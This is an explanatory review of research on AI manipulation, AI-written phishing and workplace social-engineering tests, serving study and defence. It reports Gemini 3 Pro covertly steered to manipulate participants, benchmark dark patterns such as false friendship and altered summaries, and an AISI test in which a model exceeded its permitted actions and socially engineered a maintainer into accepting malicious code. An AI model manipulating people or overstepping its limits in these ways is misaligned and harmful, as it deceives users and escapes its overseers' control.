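Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model released in late 2025, on 10,101 people recruited through crowd-working platforms. They ran nine studies, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India. They randomly assigned the participants in each study to one of three conditions.

1. In explicit steering, the researchers gave the model a covert goal, such as turning the participant against a policy, and told it to use specific manipulative cues.
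2. In non-explicit steering, the model had a covert goal but no instruction to use the cues. The researchers also told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.
3. In the control condition, participants read static cards and did not talk to an AI.

Participants in the first two conditions exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model. The cards were also slanted towards one side, so the comparison shows what a conversation with the model adds to one-sided reading, not how the conversation compares with balanced information.

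Participants gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation or the cards. In the British finance study, for example, they divided an imaginary £1,000 between a fund of the world's 500 largest companies and a riskier fund of young technology firms. Suppose a participant initially put 60% in the riskier fund. If the model argued for that fund, the researchers counted a strengthened belief only if the participant moved at least half of the other 40% into it, for a total of 80% or more. If the model argued for the safer fund, they counted a flipped belief when that fund ended up with the larger share.

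Each participant then faced two decisions with apparent consequences. In the finance studies, they could ask to discuss their strategy with a professional adviser and could stake a small extra bonus (£1 in Britain) on it. The bonus might double, stay the same or fall by half. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate some of a £3 bonus, or the local equivalent, to a campaign group. In the health studies, they could ask to consult a health adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial of a food supplement.

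Some of these actions are poor signs of harm. Asking a professional for advice is a sensible response to a chatbot's investment pitch. The finance measure also counts people who staked their bonus on their final strategy, and its definition does not require the strategy to favour the fund the model promoted.

### How much people changed

The table gives the percentage of participants who showed each outcome, calculated from the study's published counts. In each cell, the first figure is for the cards, the second for the model with only a covert goal, and the third for the model told to use manipulative cues.

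| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 47 / 55 / 56 | 17 / 42 / 49 | 58 / 50 / 59 |
| Belief flipped | 31 / 46 / 49 | 35 / 62 / 65 | 46 / 41 / 55 |
| Signed a petition or sought advice | 34 / 39 / 40 | 17 / 19 / 20 | 20 / 21 / 21 |
| Committed money | 12 / 15 / 15 | 52 / 60 / 62 | 10 / 10 / 11 |

Akbulut and colleagues report these effects as odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome in one group with the odds in another. In the finance studies, 316 participants who talked to the explicitly steered model strengthened their belief and 328 did not, compared with 99 and 489 of those who read the cards:

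odds ratio = (316 ÷ 328) ÷ (99 ÷ 489) ≈ 4.76

The odds were therefore nearly five times as high with the model, the largest effect in the study. For flipped beliefs, the odds ratios with explicit steering were 3.44 in finance, 2.10 in public policy and 1.42 in health. In health, the model with only a covert goal did worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs, with an odds ratio of 0.73.

The explicitly steered model strengthened beliefs in 59% of the health participants and 49% of the finance participants. King (2026) notes in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's summary of the research, that the model was least effective on health, but this is true only relative to the cards. The odds ratio was much larger in finance mainly because the finance cards strengthened only 17% of beliefs, compared with 58% for the health cards. The health cards contained what looked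 like reviews from other users, while the finance cards gave analysts' opinions. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that differences between the cards may partly explain the differences between topics.

Participants who talked to the non-explicitly steered model rated its knowledge at 2.8 on a five-point scale in health and 4.3 in public policy, and found it more repetitive on health. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training may have made the model stick closely to the information in its instructions.

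The model changed participants' opinions more easily than it got them to commit money. Finance was the only area where it significantly increased the share who committed money, and there just over half of those who read the cards were already willing to invest. In politics, it changed many stated views on policy but had no significant effect on donations.

Results for Indian participants differed significantly from those for British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, whereas British and American results differed from each other in only 5 of 12. In the health and policy studies, Indian participants were more likely to take the actions on offer but less likely to strengthen their beliefs. However, the researchers pooled the conditions for these tests, so the differences may reflect how willing people in each country were to sign or pay, rather than how strongly the model influenced them.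 Participants also discussed different policies, such as farm subsidies in India and tax breaks for private schools in Britain. The comparison is a good reason to test in more than one country, but it can't show where the model is most manipulative.

### More cues, but not reliably more influence

To measure propensity, the researchers had a second language model check every response in the policy conversations for the eight cues. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of responses when the researchers had told Gemini to use the cues, and in 8.8% when they had given it only a covert goal. Appeals to fear, othering, and appeals to guilt were the most common.

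Explicit steering more than tripled the cue rate, but it hardly changed the outcomes. In the policy studies, it raised the share of flipped beliefs from 46% to 49%, and none of the four outcomes differed significantly between the two AI conditions. Across all three subjects, explicit steering did significantly better in only 3 of 12 comparisons, two of them in health. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that propensity doesn't consistently predict efficacy, so researchers need to measure both.

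The cues may still have an effect despite this result. The difference in flipped beliefs, calculated from the published counts, has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, so the true effect could be anything from a small fall to a rise of almost ten points. The conditions also differed in more than their cues, because only the non-explicit prompt is described as forbidding deception. The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, because they had checked the labelling model only on that subject, so nobody knows how many more cues participants saw in the health conversations, where explicit steering did more to change beliefs.

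Different cues may also have opposing effects. Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change their beliefs when it maligned others or cast doubt on outside sources. If these associations are causal, some of the most common cues make the model less persuasive. But the researchers did not correct for the number of associations they tested. The cause could also run the other way, with a model appealing to guilt because a participant is already resisting.

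Labelling errors add to the uncertainty. The labelling model was right on 94.8% of clear examples that university experts had labelled. On a harder set, made up of responses that an earlier version of the model had flagged, it matched human labels only 57.3% of the time. Some of this difficulty comes from the definitions. For example, a warning counts as an appeal to fear only if it exaggerates the danger, which a reader may not be able to tell from the transcript.

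The human labels for the hard cases may not have been much better. When experts reviewed a small sample, Akbulut and colleagues measured agreement using Krippendorff's alpha, which, like Cohen's kappa, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance. The experts' agreement was 0.15 with the labelling model and −0.05 with the lay raters. Random labelling errors tend to hide real associations, so the link between cues and outcomes may be stronger than it looks. False alarms probably don't explain most of the 8.8%, because the labelling model flagged only 1.9% of responses in simulated conversations where Gemini had no side to promote.

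The total number of manipulation techniques a model uses is a poor measure of the harm that results. A total gives an appeal to fear the same weight as an attack on the news media, although the two may have opposite effects. A developer could improve a model's score by training it to avoid appeals to fear, without making it any less persuasive. The count is still useful as a measure of conduct if, as Akbulut and colleagues argue, trying to bypass someone's reasoning wrongs them even when the attempt fails.

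Google relies mainly on efficacy when it decides whether to release a model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when its only instruction was to help the user decide. A study of 610 people in the UK found no significant difference in efficacy between the two models. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was below its threshold for harmful manipulation, which requires a model to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably result in severe harm. Google released the model and said it would monitor the rise in cues and explore further mitigations.

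### Efficacy includes honest persuasion

The efficacy measure has a different weakness. It counts every change of mind, whatever the cause. A participant who came to oppose a farm subsidy after learning that middlemen steal the fertiliser counts the same as one whom the model frightened with an invented famine. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call the measure "persuasive efficacy", not manipulative efficacy. Good arguments probably account for some of the measured efficacy. The paper cites experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues in which the richness of a model's factual content was one of the main influences on its persuasiveness.

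Also, a change of mind is harmful only if it goes against the person's own interests, which the experiment did not measure independently. Reasonable people disagree about the policies, and an investor might sensibly choose either fund.

The comparison between explicit and non-explicit steering comes closest in the study to isolating the effect of manipulation, but even the non-explicitly steered model used some cues. A cleaner test would give two groups the same facts and recommendation, and add a single cue to one group's conversation. Meincke and colleagues took a similar approach when they used matched prompts to test persuasion on models. With people, this design could show whether an appeal to fear reduces compliance or whether the model just makes one when the participant is already unconvinced.

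### Testing without volunteers

Human studies are slow and costly, so researchers also use automated tests to look for manipulative behaviour. In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models for dark patterns, a term from interface design for features that steer users against their own intentions. They wrote example prompts likely to provoke such behaviour, used language models to produce more, and reviewed the results to reach a final set of 660 prompts. Each model answered every prompt once, and three of the 14 then judged all the answers, including their own.

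On average, the judges found the dark pattern in 48% of conversations. The rate ranged from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, all of which are now old models.

| Category | What the judges looked for | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it | 79% |
| User retention | Encouraging a false sense of friendship | 77% |
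| Harmful generation | Producing harmful content | 55% |
| Anthropomorphism | Suggesting that the chatbot is a person | 35% |
| Brand bias | Favouring the developer's own products | 29% |
| Sycophancy | Being even slightly dishonest to reinforce the user's views | 13% |

None of these categories matches any of Akbulut and colleagues' eight cues, although several appear elsewhere on El-Sayed and colleagues' map. A model could therefore do well on one test and badly on the other. Harmful generation also does not fit the usual definition of manipulation, because a user who asks for harmful content and gets it may not have been manipulated. Leaving that category out would lower the average only slightly, to 47%.

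The benchmark is useful for comparing models quickly on identical prompts. But because the prompts were designed to provoke dark patterns, the 48% does not measure how often such patterns occur in ordinary use. The judges may also be biased. Kran and colleagues found that Gemini judged brand bias in Google's own models more leniently than the other two judges did. Above all, no users took part, so the benchmark can't measure whether a false offer of friendship keeps anyone talking or changes any decision.

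Simulated users allow longer conversations but can distort the results. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced the human participants with another model, the share of Gemini's responses containing a cue rose from 30.3% to 64.5% with explicit steering, and from 8.8% to 22.3% without it. Explicit steering still produced the higher rate, but both rates more than doubled. The researchers attribute this to differences in how real and simulated participants behave.

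Another inexpensive test checks whether a model will try to persuade someone. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that recent OpenAI and Anthropic models almost never agreed to attempt persuasion on topics such as radicalisation. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, without a jailbreak. A refusal prevents that attempt however persuasive the model is, so this test is informative about misuse, though it can't show how many people would be persuaded.

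### Small stakes and significant harm

The Gemini experiment could not ethically expose people to serious harm, so the researchers limited the money at stake to small bonuses and invented the funds, supplements and campaign groups. A review board at Google DeepMind, chaired by independent academics, supervised the experiment. The researchers misled participants about what they had invented and prohibited them from leaving the browser window to check whether the campaign groups existed. Afterwards, every participant saw a video and a written explanation and had to take a quiz on them.

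These precautions make it hard to predict what would happen outside the laboratory. People may think less carefully about a £1 bonus than about their savings, which would make the model look more persuasive than it is. But a real manipulator could spend weeks gaining someone's trust, use personal information or choose a vulnerable target. The experiment measured beliefs soon after one conversation, so it can't show how long the changes lasted. The researchers used more adversarial instructions with simulated users than they considered acceptable with people, so the human results don't cover the most aggressive manipulation they tested.

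Akbulut and colleagues argue that small harms still matter because they could add up across a large population. That is plausible, but it depends on people behaving similarly when the decision is real. King cautions that the results may not predict real-world behaviour, and says Google DeepMind is exploring how to ethically test more sensitive subjects, such as deeply held personal beliefs. Other researchers have already studied decisions outside policy, money and health. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with 233 people that included emotional decisions, such as how to resolve a conflict.

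Manipulation can also occur in tests that weren't designed to study it. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a cybersecurity test in which a model went beyond its permitted actions and used social engineering to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. One incident isn't enough to tell how common such behaviour is, but the target maintained real software and was not a volunteer in an experiment.

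The gap between small stakes and serious harm also matters in law, because Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans manipulative practices only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The 2023 draft that El-Sayed and colleagues quote also requires that the system use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, and thereby cause them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made.

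The Gemini experiment provides evidence on parts of this definition. The cue counts show whether a model uses some manipulative techniques, and the comparison with the cards shows whether talking to it changes decisions. The experiment does not directly show whether those techniques impaired anyone's judgement, and by design it caused no significant harm. A model that often tried to frighten users but rarely influenced them would have high propensity and might still fall outside Article 5.

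No review board would allow researchers to cause serious harm, so evidence of it would have to come mainly from systems already in use. El-Sayed and colleagues recommend monitoring these systems and giving users a dedicated way to report manipulation. Such reports could reveal serious harm, but they would miss people who never realised that a model had manipulated them.

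## Testing and training people against social engineering

Many organisations test their staff with simulated attacks, usually phishing emails, which are fraudulent messages that try to get the reader to click a link, open a file or give away a password. These tests reach people at work, while they are busy with other things, so they come closer to real conditions than most laboratory studies of manipulation by models. They also show that teaching people the techniques helps little. In the most careful trial so far, trained staff clicked on simulated phishing links only slightly less often than untrained staff.

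### How an authorised exercise works

An exercise based on a catalogue has five steps.

1. **Agree the scope.** Managers and testers settle whom the testers may contact, by which channels, which subjects are off limits and who can stop the exercise.
2. **Choose the techniques.** The testers look at attacks that the organisation and others like it have suffered, and pick the matching catalogue entries. A hospital that keeps receiving false invoices would test claims of authority before romance scams.
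3. **Send the simulated approaches.** The testers assign staff to messages at random, so that a difference in results does not just reflect who received which message.
4. **Record the responses.** These include clicks, passwords entered and reports to the security team.
5. **Report by technique.** The report gives results for groups of staff, not named people, and shows which techniques worked and which ones nobody tested.

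The last step is difficult because a click rate measures the response to a whole message, not to a single technique. For example, an email from a supposed director usually sets a deadline too. To measure the effect of the claimed authority, testers would need a second email that differs only in that respect, as in Meincke and colleagues' matched prompts for models. Neither of the two large workplace trials described below did this, so their results can't be used to rank the techniques.

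Click counts can also misrepresent how staff responded. In a trial at UC San Diego Health, a large Californian healthcare provider, a mail filter quarantined nearly all the test messages for one group in each of two months. Microsoft's software also opened some of the links to check them, which looked like staff clicking. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, had to remove both errors before analysing the results. Testers normally set the filter to let their messages through, so an exercise measures how well people resist once the technical defences have failed.

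Clicking a link in a phishing message may do no harm if the reader then closes the page, and reporting the message quickly can protect everyone else who received it. *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing* (Townsend, 2026) describes an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks that supports measuring leaked passwords and reports as well as clicks.

### Making click rates comparable

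If 20% of staff click on a simulated phishing email in March and 10% click on another in June, they may have become more careful, or the June email may have been easier to spot. NIST has reported click rates from 3.2% to 49.3% across different exercises. Its Phish Scale rates how hard an email is to recognise as phishing, so testers can take this into account. The *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) explains how to apply it.

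The tester first counts cues, the features of an email that might reveal that it is phishing. The guide lists 23 kinds, such as spelling mistakes, a disguised link, a generic greeting and a sense of urgency. Each instance is counted separately, so five spelling mistakes are five cues.

The tester then scores how well the email's story fits its readers, which the guide calls premise alignment. Five elements each get an even number from 0 to 8. They are the email's resemblance to a real workplace process (P), its relevance to the readers' work (W), its fit with current events (E), the worry it causes about not clicking (C), and the readers' earlier training or warnings about such emails (T). Training makes detection easier, so the tester subtracts it:

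premise alignment = P + W + E + C − T

The alignment score ranges from −8 to 32. Alignment is weak at 10 or below, medium from 11 to 17, and strong at 18 or above. The difficulty rating combines the alignment with the cues.

| Number of cues | Strong alignment | Medium alignment | Weak alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few (1–8) | Very difficult | Very difficult | Moderately difficult |
| Some (9–14) | Very difficult | Moderately difficult | Moderately to least difficult |
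| Many (15 or more) | Moderately difficult | Moderately difficult | Least difficult |

Suppose a hospital tests an email about changes to the nurses' rota, and the email has six cues. For nurses, the scores might be 6 + 8 + 4 + 2 − 4 = 16, which makes the email very difficult to detect. For outside contractors who don't use the rota, they might be 2 + 0 + 4 + 2 − 4 = 4, which makes it only moderately difficult, so a 20% click rate would be more worrying among the contractors.

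The scale gives only a rough category, so a tester can't use it to correct the click rate. Dawkins and Jacobs also advise each organisation to adapt the scale to its own staff and apply it consistently, so it is better suited to comparing exercises within one organisation than across organisations.

The guide's scoring is hard to reconcile with a catalogue of manipulation techniques. It counts urgency, threats, limited-time offers and posing as an authority figure as cues, and it rates an email as easier to detect the more cues it contains. But attackers use these techniques because they expect them to work. The guide says that a cue may either compel readers to click or alert them, yet it scores cues only as alerts. Imitating a work process counts both as a cue, which makes the email easier to detect, and as alignment, which makes it harder.

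### Phishing emails written by AI

Fred Heiding, a researcher at Harvard, has led a series of experiments on whether language models can write effective phishing emails. The first, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023), also tested the V-Triad, a set of rules for making an email look credible, suit its reader and behave as the reader expects. Arun Vishwanath, a coauthor of the study, had developed the rules. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* recruited 112 people at Harvard, divided them at random into four groups, and sent each group a different email offering a gift card for the same coffee chain.

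Some participants never responded to anything, perhaps because they rarely read their email, so Heiding and colleagues calculated click rates with and without them.

| Who wrote the email | Clicked, of all participants | Clicked, of active participants |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals (an existing phishing email, the control) | 19% | 28% |
| GPT-4 without the manual | 30% | 44% |
| People with the manual | 69% | 79% |
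| GPT-4 with the manual | 43% | 81% |

GPT-4's email drew more clicks with the manual, but the experiment leaves open whether the manual was the reason. The click rate was 13 percentage points higher among all participants and 37 points higher among active ones. The rates for active participants are inflated, because anyone who clicked counted as active, while someone who didn't click counted only if they answered a later survey. The comparison among all participants is fairer, but with about 28 people in each group, the 13-point gap has a margin of error of roughly 25 points either way.

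The emails that people wrote using the manual did far better than the control, and the difference was statistically significant. But this is weak evidence that the persuasion techniques themselves work. The manual's emails also had a logo and named the readers' university, and each group saw only one email, so the experiment compares four particular emails.

A year later, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested spear phishing, which uses personalised emails. They randomly assigned 101 participants, most of them from universities, to four groups. For two of the groups, a program searched the web for information about each person and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the emails. When the program worked alone, 54% of recipients clicked, the same rate as for an email by human experts. The rate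 was 56% when a person could correct the program's work, and 12% for a control email based on ordinary spam.

With about 25 people per group, one click changes a group's click rate by four percentage points, so the true rates for the AI and the experts could differ by more than 25 points. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, while the program wrote a different one for each person. Every group except the control received emails based on Cialdini's principles and the V-Triad, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of those persuasion rules. The clearest result is that the program was cheaper. Researching and writing an email by hand took about 34 minutes per person, while the program did it for about four cents.

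Language models were also good at catching these emails. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. With only 18 legitimate emails tested, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 15%, which would make the filter unusable in a busy office. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) is the journal version of the experiment and reports the same click rates, so its later date doesn't mean it tested newer models.

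In the third experiment, described in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' groups in California. Twelve people, or 11%, clicked on a link, which is about one click for every 22 emails. There was no control group, so it is unclear whether ordinary phishing emails would have drawn as many clicks. The participants knew they were in a study about email, which may have made them more careful.

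### Larger and newer tests

The 54% from 2024 looks much less typical beside a far larger experiment. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) tested 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university, as part of its regular phishing training. AI-written personalised emails had a click rate of 10.0%. Generic emails had a click rate of about 4%, whether a person or an AI wrote them. The rate was 24.2% for 100 personalised emails written by a researcher with expertise in phishing, who spent at most seven minutes on each.

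Czybik and colleagues say that AI personalisation nearly tripled the click rate, but this probably overstates its effect. Only people with information about them online could receive a personalised email, while most of those who got generic emails had no such information. The researchers also sent generic emails to some people with online information, and the published click rates for this group average about 7% for the AI-written version and 5% for the human-written one. Compared with these rates, personalisation raised clicks by a factor of roughly 1.5 to 2.

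More information about a person did not make the emails work better. The click rate was 12.7% for people with little information online and 6.3% for those with the most. Czybik and colleagues found that when the models had more material, they used fewer specific details from it and drifted off topic. People with a large online presence may also be warier, although they were not significantly better at avoiding generic emails.

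The click rate was probably lower because these staff had received a warning and training material a week before the emails began, and because the models were small enough for an attacker to run on their own computer. When the researchers tested the university's spam filter, it flagged only one of 3,949 emails.

In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) told 180 American workers that they would see simulated phishing emails, and asked them to rate how convincing each one was and say what they would do with it. GPT-4o wrote the emails at four levels of personal detail, from the name of the workplace up to a colleague and a shared project. With each extra level, the odds that someone would say they'd click rose by 28%, making them about 2.1 times as high (1.28³) for the most detailed emails as for the least detailed. Accurate details about someone's job made an email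 more credible, but wrong or vague ones aroused suspicion.

Neither Czybik nor Francia used a leading model of 2026, so their results may understate what current systems can do. But criminals may make poor use of the systems they have. In its post *2026* (2026), Proofpoint, which sells email security, describes criminals' use of AI in email attacks as much sloppier than the warnings suggest.

### An AI system that uses the Cognitive Attack Taxonomy

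A catalogue that links weaknesses to techniques could in principle guide an automated test of people, much as PIAtlas guides AutoPI's attacks on models. Matthew Canham demonstrated this in August 2024 at the conference where he released the Cognitive Attack Taxonomy. According to BSides Las Vegas, his system combined several AI models with attack graphs drawn from the taxonomy. It assessed a target's vulnerabilities, identified a way to exploit them, selected techniques and launched a simulated attack. The talk included example attack graphs for a senior executive and a human resources manager.

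The published description gives no success rates and does not compare the system with one that had no catalogue. The demonstration therefore shows that software can carry out the steps in sequence, but not that the taxonomy made the attack more convincing. Heiding and colleagues' 2024 program also profiled its targets before writing to them, and it fooled people, but it relied on Cialdini's short list and the V-Triad. A useful test would give the same AI system a long catalogue, a short one or none, and compare the results on volunteers.

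### Does training protect people?

The UC San Diego Health trial is the best evidence on ordinary workplace training. In the trial, 19,789 employees each received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. The employer randomly assigned them to four training groups and a control group, and varied the order of the emails. Employees in the training groups who clicked the link saw a page on how to recognise phishing. The page was either general or about the email they had just fallen for, and either plain text or an interactive exercise. Employees in the control group who clicked saw only an error message.

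Training reduced the failure rate by 1.7 percentage points. Averaged over the ten emails, about 13.8% of the control group clicked, compared with 12.0% of the trained groups. The choice of email mattered far more. Only 1.8% clicked on a message about an Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about the holiday policy. An organisation that tracks its click rate without a control group could easily credit training for a drop caused by a less convincing email.

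Over the eight months, 56% of staff clicked at least once. If everyone had been equally likely to click on a given email, the figure would have been about 65%. Some people were therefore more prone to click than others, but clicking was still widespread.

One reason for the small effect is that hardly anyone took the training. Only those who clicked saw it, a median of 10% of staff in a given month. Over half of the sessions lasted less than ten seconds, and people completed 24% of them. The trial therefore measures the effect of offering this kind of training, which is what an employer needs to know, but it is weaker evidence of what attentive reading would achieve.

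People who completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of failing later than those who started one and left, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the difference, because people who completed the plain-text training showed no such improvement. Their argument isn't decisive, since answering a set of questions takes more effort than clicking a button at the bottom of a page and may attract a more careful group. Each additional plain-text session completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of failing. Selection may explain this too, because only people who kept failing could complete several sessions.

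All staff also had to take a general security course every year. People who had finished it in the past month were no less likely to click than people who were overdue. The course either had no benefit or its benefit faded within weeks.

Other workplace trials have also found little or no benefit from phishing training. Ho and colleagues cite a 15-month study of 14,000 employees by Lain and colleagues, in which people who received training did slightly worse than those who did not. In a later, smaller study by the same team, training helped a little, but no more than an email warning of consequences for further failures. This suggests that training helps by reminding people that phishing exists, not by teaching them to recognise it.

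### Recognising a technique and resisting it

Another approach, inoculation, teaches people about manipulation techniques before they meet them, often through weakened examples. For *Psychological Inoculation Improves Resilience against Misinformation on Social Media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) made five short videos about techniques common in misinformation, including emotional language, scapegoating and false choices between two options. In six randomised experiments with 6,464 people, viewers became better at recognising the techniques and at telling trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones. The researchers then showed two of the videos as YouTube advertisements to about 5.4 million people. Viewers who answered a test question within a day recognised the technique about 5% more often than people who had not seen the video.

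People can score well on such tests by distrusting everything. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed earlier studies of inoculation games and concluded that the games mostly made players more suspicious of all news, true or false. But a 2025 meta-analysis of 33 experiments, with 37,025 participants, separated accuracy from general suspicion and found that inoculation improved accuracy without increasing suspicion. The results may differ because the meta-analysis had far more data and included videos as well as games.

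Recognising a technique is only a first step towards resisting it. Most inoculation studies ask people to judge posts, which alerts them to possible manipulation. McPhedran and colleagues (2023) came closer to measuring behaviour by letting people in the UK browse an imitation social media feed. Inoculation cut engagement with misinformation by about half, compared with a quarter for warning labels. This is encouraging, but deciding whether to like a false post is different from deciding whether to answer an apparent request from one's manager.

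In laboratory studies, security training reliably improves quiz scores and the ability to pick out phishing emails from a set. Participants in those studies know they are looking for fraud, so the same knowledge may help less at work. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants with moderate knowledge of phishing still found AI-written emails realistic and less suspicious than ordinary phishing emails.

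The techniques are also poor evidence of fraud, because honest messages use them too. Real managers set deadlines, and real IT departments ask people to update their passwords. Someone who treats every urgent email as suspicious will either start ignoring the warning sign or waste time on honest messages. It is more useful to check any request involving money or a password by another route, such as calling the sender on a known number.

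Most of these benefits also fade quickly. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which quiz scores returned to their old level within four to five months, and one in which the gain disappeared after a month. One meta-analysis found that inoculation begins to weaken within about two weeks. Maertens and colleagues found that texts and videos still had an effect after about a month, that the effect of games wore off sooner, and that a reminder made the effect last longer. Annual training is therefore too infrequent, even if its content is good.

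The UC San Diego researchers recommend relying more on technical protection, according to HR Dive, a news site for human resources managers. They suggest two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, and password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website, even if an email has convinced the employee that a fake site is real.

### Consent and harm to staff

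A test is realistic only if people do not know it is happening, which conflicts with informed consent. The experiments handled this conflict differently.

| Study | What people knew beforehand | Could they decline? |
|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues, 2023 and 2024 | That they would receive marketing emails | Yes, but without knowing the real purpose |
| Ho and colleagues | That simulations took place, but not when | No |
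| Czybik and colleagues | That a phishing exercise would follow within weeks | No |
| Francia and colleagues | That every email was simulated phishing | Yes |

Heiding and colleagues deceived volunteers with the approval of a university review board and told them the truth afterwards. Czybik and colleagues had no such board and instead obtained approval from the data protection officers, the university's management and an elected staff council. The university did not allow staff to opt out of its security training. The researchers read every AI-written email before sending it, removed four as unsuitable, and recorded clicks without names. They argue that the extra risk was small because staff would have received simulated phishing anyway.

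UC San Diego Health promised its staff that their results would not affect their jobs. The only debriefing was the training pages, so people in the control group who clicked saw an error message that didn't tell them they had failed a test. A review board decided that the academics' analysis did not count as research on human subjects, because the employer had already collected the data and removed the names. That decision settles the academics' obligations, but not whether an employer should deceive its own staff every month.

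The subject of a test email can do harm even when no data is at risk. In December 2020 GoDaddy, an American web-hosting company, sent its staff a test email that promised a $650 holiday bonus. About 500 people fell for it. Two days later they learned that there was no bonus and they had to repeat their security training. The Copper Courier, an Arizona news site, reported the story, and GoDaddy apologised to employees who had found the test insensitive.

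Criminals also promise bonuses, as the test's defenders could point out, and the UC San Diego results show that messages about holidays and other conditions of work can be among the most effective. But a criminal's email doesn't damage trust between staff and their employer in the same way. If employees come to suspect that messages from the company are traps, they may ignore real ones or hesitate to report their own mistakes, and the security team depends on those reports. Research on the wider effects on staff is mixed. Ho and colleagues cite some studies that found stress and fatigue, and others in which staff who agreed to interviews described the exercises as useful.

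An organisation can study the most upsetting topics without deceiving anyone. Francia and colleagues chose an open survey because their emails named real colleagues and projects, and sending them to real inboxes could have harmed people who had never agreed to take part. The survey measured only what people said they would do, so it can't replace a field test. But a security team can use such a survey to learn which details make a false bonus or redundancy notice believable.

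## What publishing a catalogue gives to attackers

When a security team learns which details make a fake bonus notice believable, it also learns how to write one, and so does anyone who reads its results. Whether publication does harm depends on the uplift, meaning how much more an attacker can do with the publication than without it, or how much less time or money the attack takes. A fraudster who already poses as the victim's bank gains nothing from reading that people tend to obey their bank. Someone who has never run a scam might gain a little, and someone with an AI system that can act on written descriptions might gain more.

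### Four kinds of content

A publication on manipulation can contain names and definitions, success rates, worked examples, and software that carries out the attacks, and these differ in how much they help an attacker. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) suggest asking whether a release only documents a weakness or materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources an attacker needs to exploit it.

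Names and definitions show an attacker the range of techniques to try. Attackers used to have to do the harder part themselves, which was turning "claim authority" into a message that would fool a particular target. A language model can now do much of that work. AutoPI, for example, writes attacks on AI assistants from PIAtlas's definitions. Leaving the examples out of a catalogue therefore protects people less than it once did, at least against attackers whose model won't refuse the task.

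Success rates save failed attempts. Suppose a catalogue has 40 techniques, four of them work on a given target, and an attacker tries them in random order. The average number of attempts up to the first success is:

(40 + 1) ÷ (4 + 1) = 8.2

A reliable ranking would cut the number of attempts an attacker needs from eight to one. Saving seven attempts barely helps a program that can make hundreds of attempts on a model. It could be decisive for someone phoning a help desk, where the third odd call may alert the security team. But researchers have mostly measured individual techniques on models, where the ranking matters least. The large workplace phishing trials measured whole emails, so a caller could not use them to choose a technique. Rankings also transfer badly from one model to another.

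An attacker can copy a worked example immediately, without needing the skill to write one. Its value to the attacker depends on how long it keeps working. The developer of a hosted model can train it to refuse a published jailbreak. Maple and colleagues point out that nobody can centrally patch an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, so a jailbreak may keep working on every copy already in use. A mail filter can block the exact wording of a published phishing email, but a criminal can keep the story and have a model reword it.

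Software reduces both the labour and the expertise an attack requires, so it probably helps the least skilled attackers most. The phishing program that Heiding and colleagues tested in 2024 made personalised emails far cheaper to produce without using a long catalogue of techniques, so the saving came from automation.

### What attackers already know

Professional fraudsters have their own playbooks. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) reports interviews with 145 insiders from the compounds that run romance-baiting scams, in which a scammer slowly wins a victim's trust and then steers them to a fraudulent investment platform. The workers, many of whom were forced into the job by traffickers, each keep dozens of conversations going at once. The compounds already use detailed playbooks and psychological tactics that they have refined for efficiency, so a list of persuasion principles would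 teach them very little.

Amateurs can look up manipulation techniques in sales manuals and psychology textbooks. A language model trained on those books will usually list the techniques on request, since teachers and security trainers ask for the same information. Lists of weaknesses in AI systems are public too. For example, *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) describes 41 recurring patterns in how language models come to treat untrusted text as authoritative.

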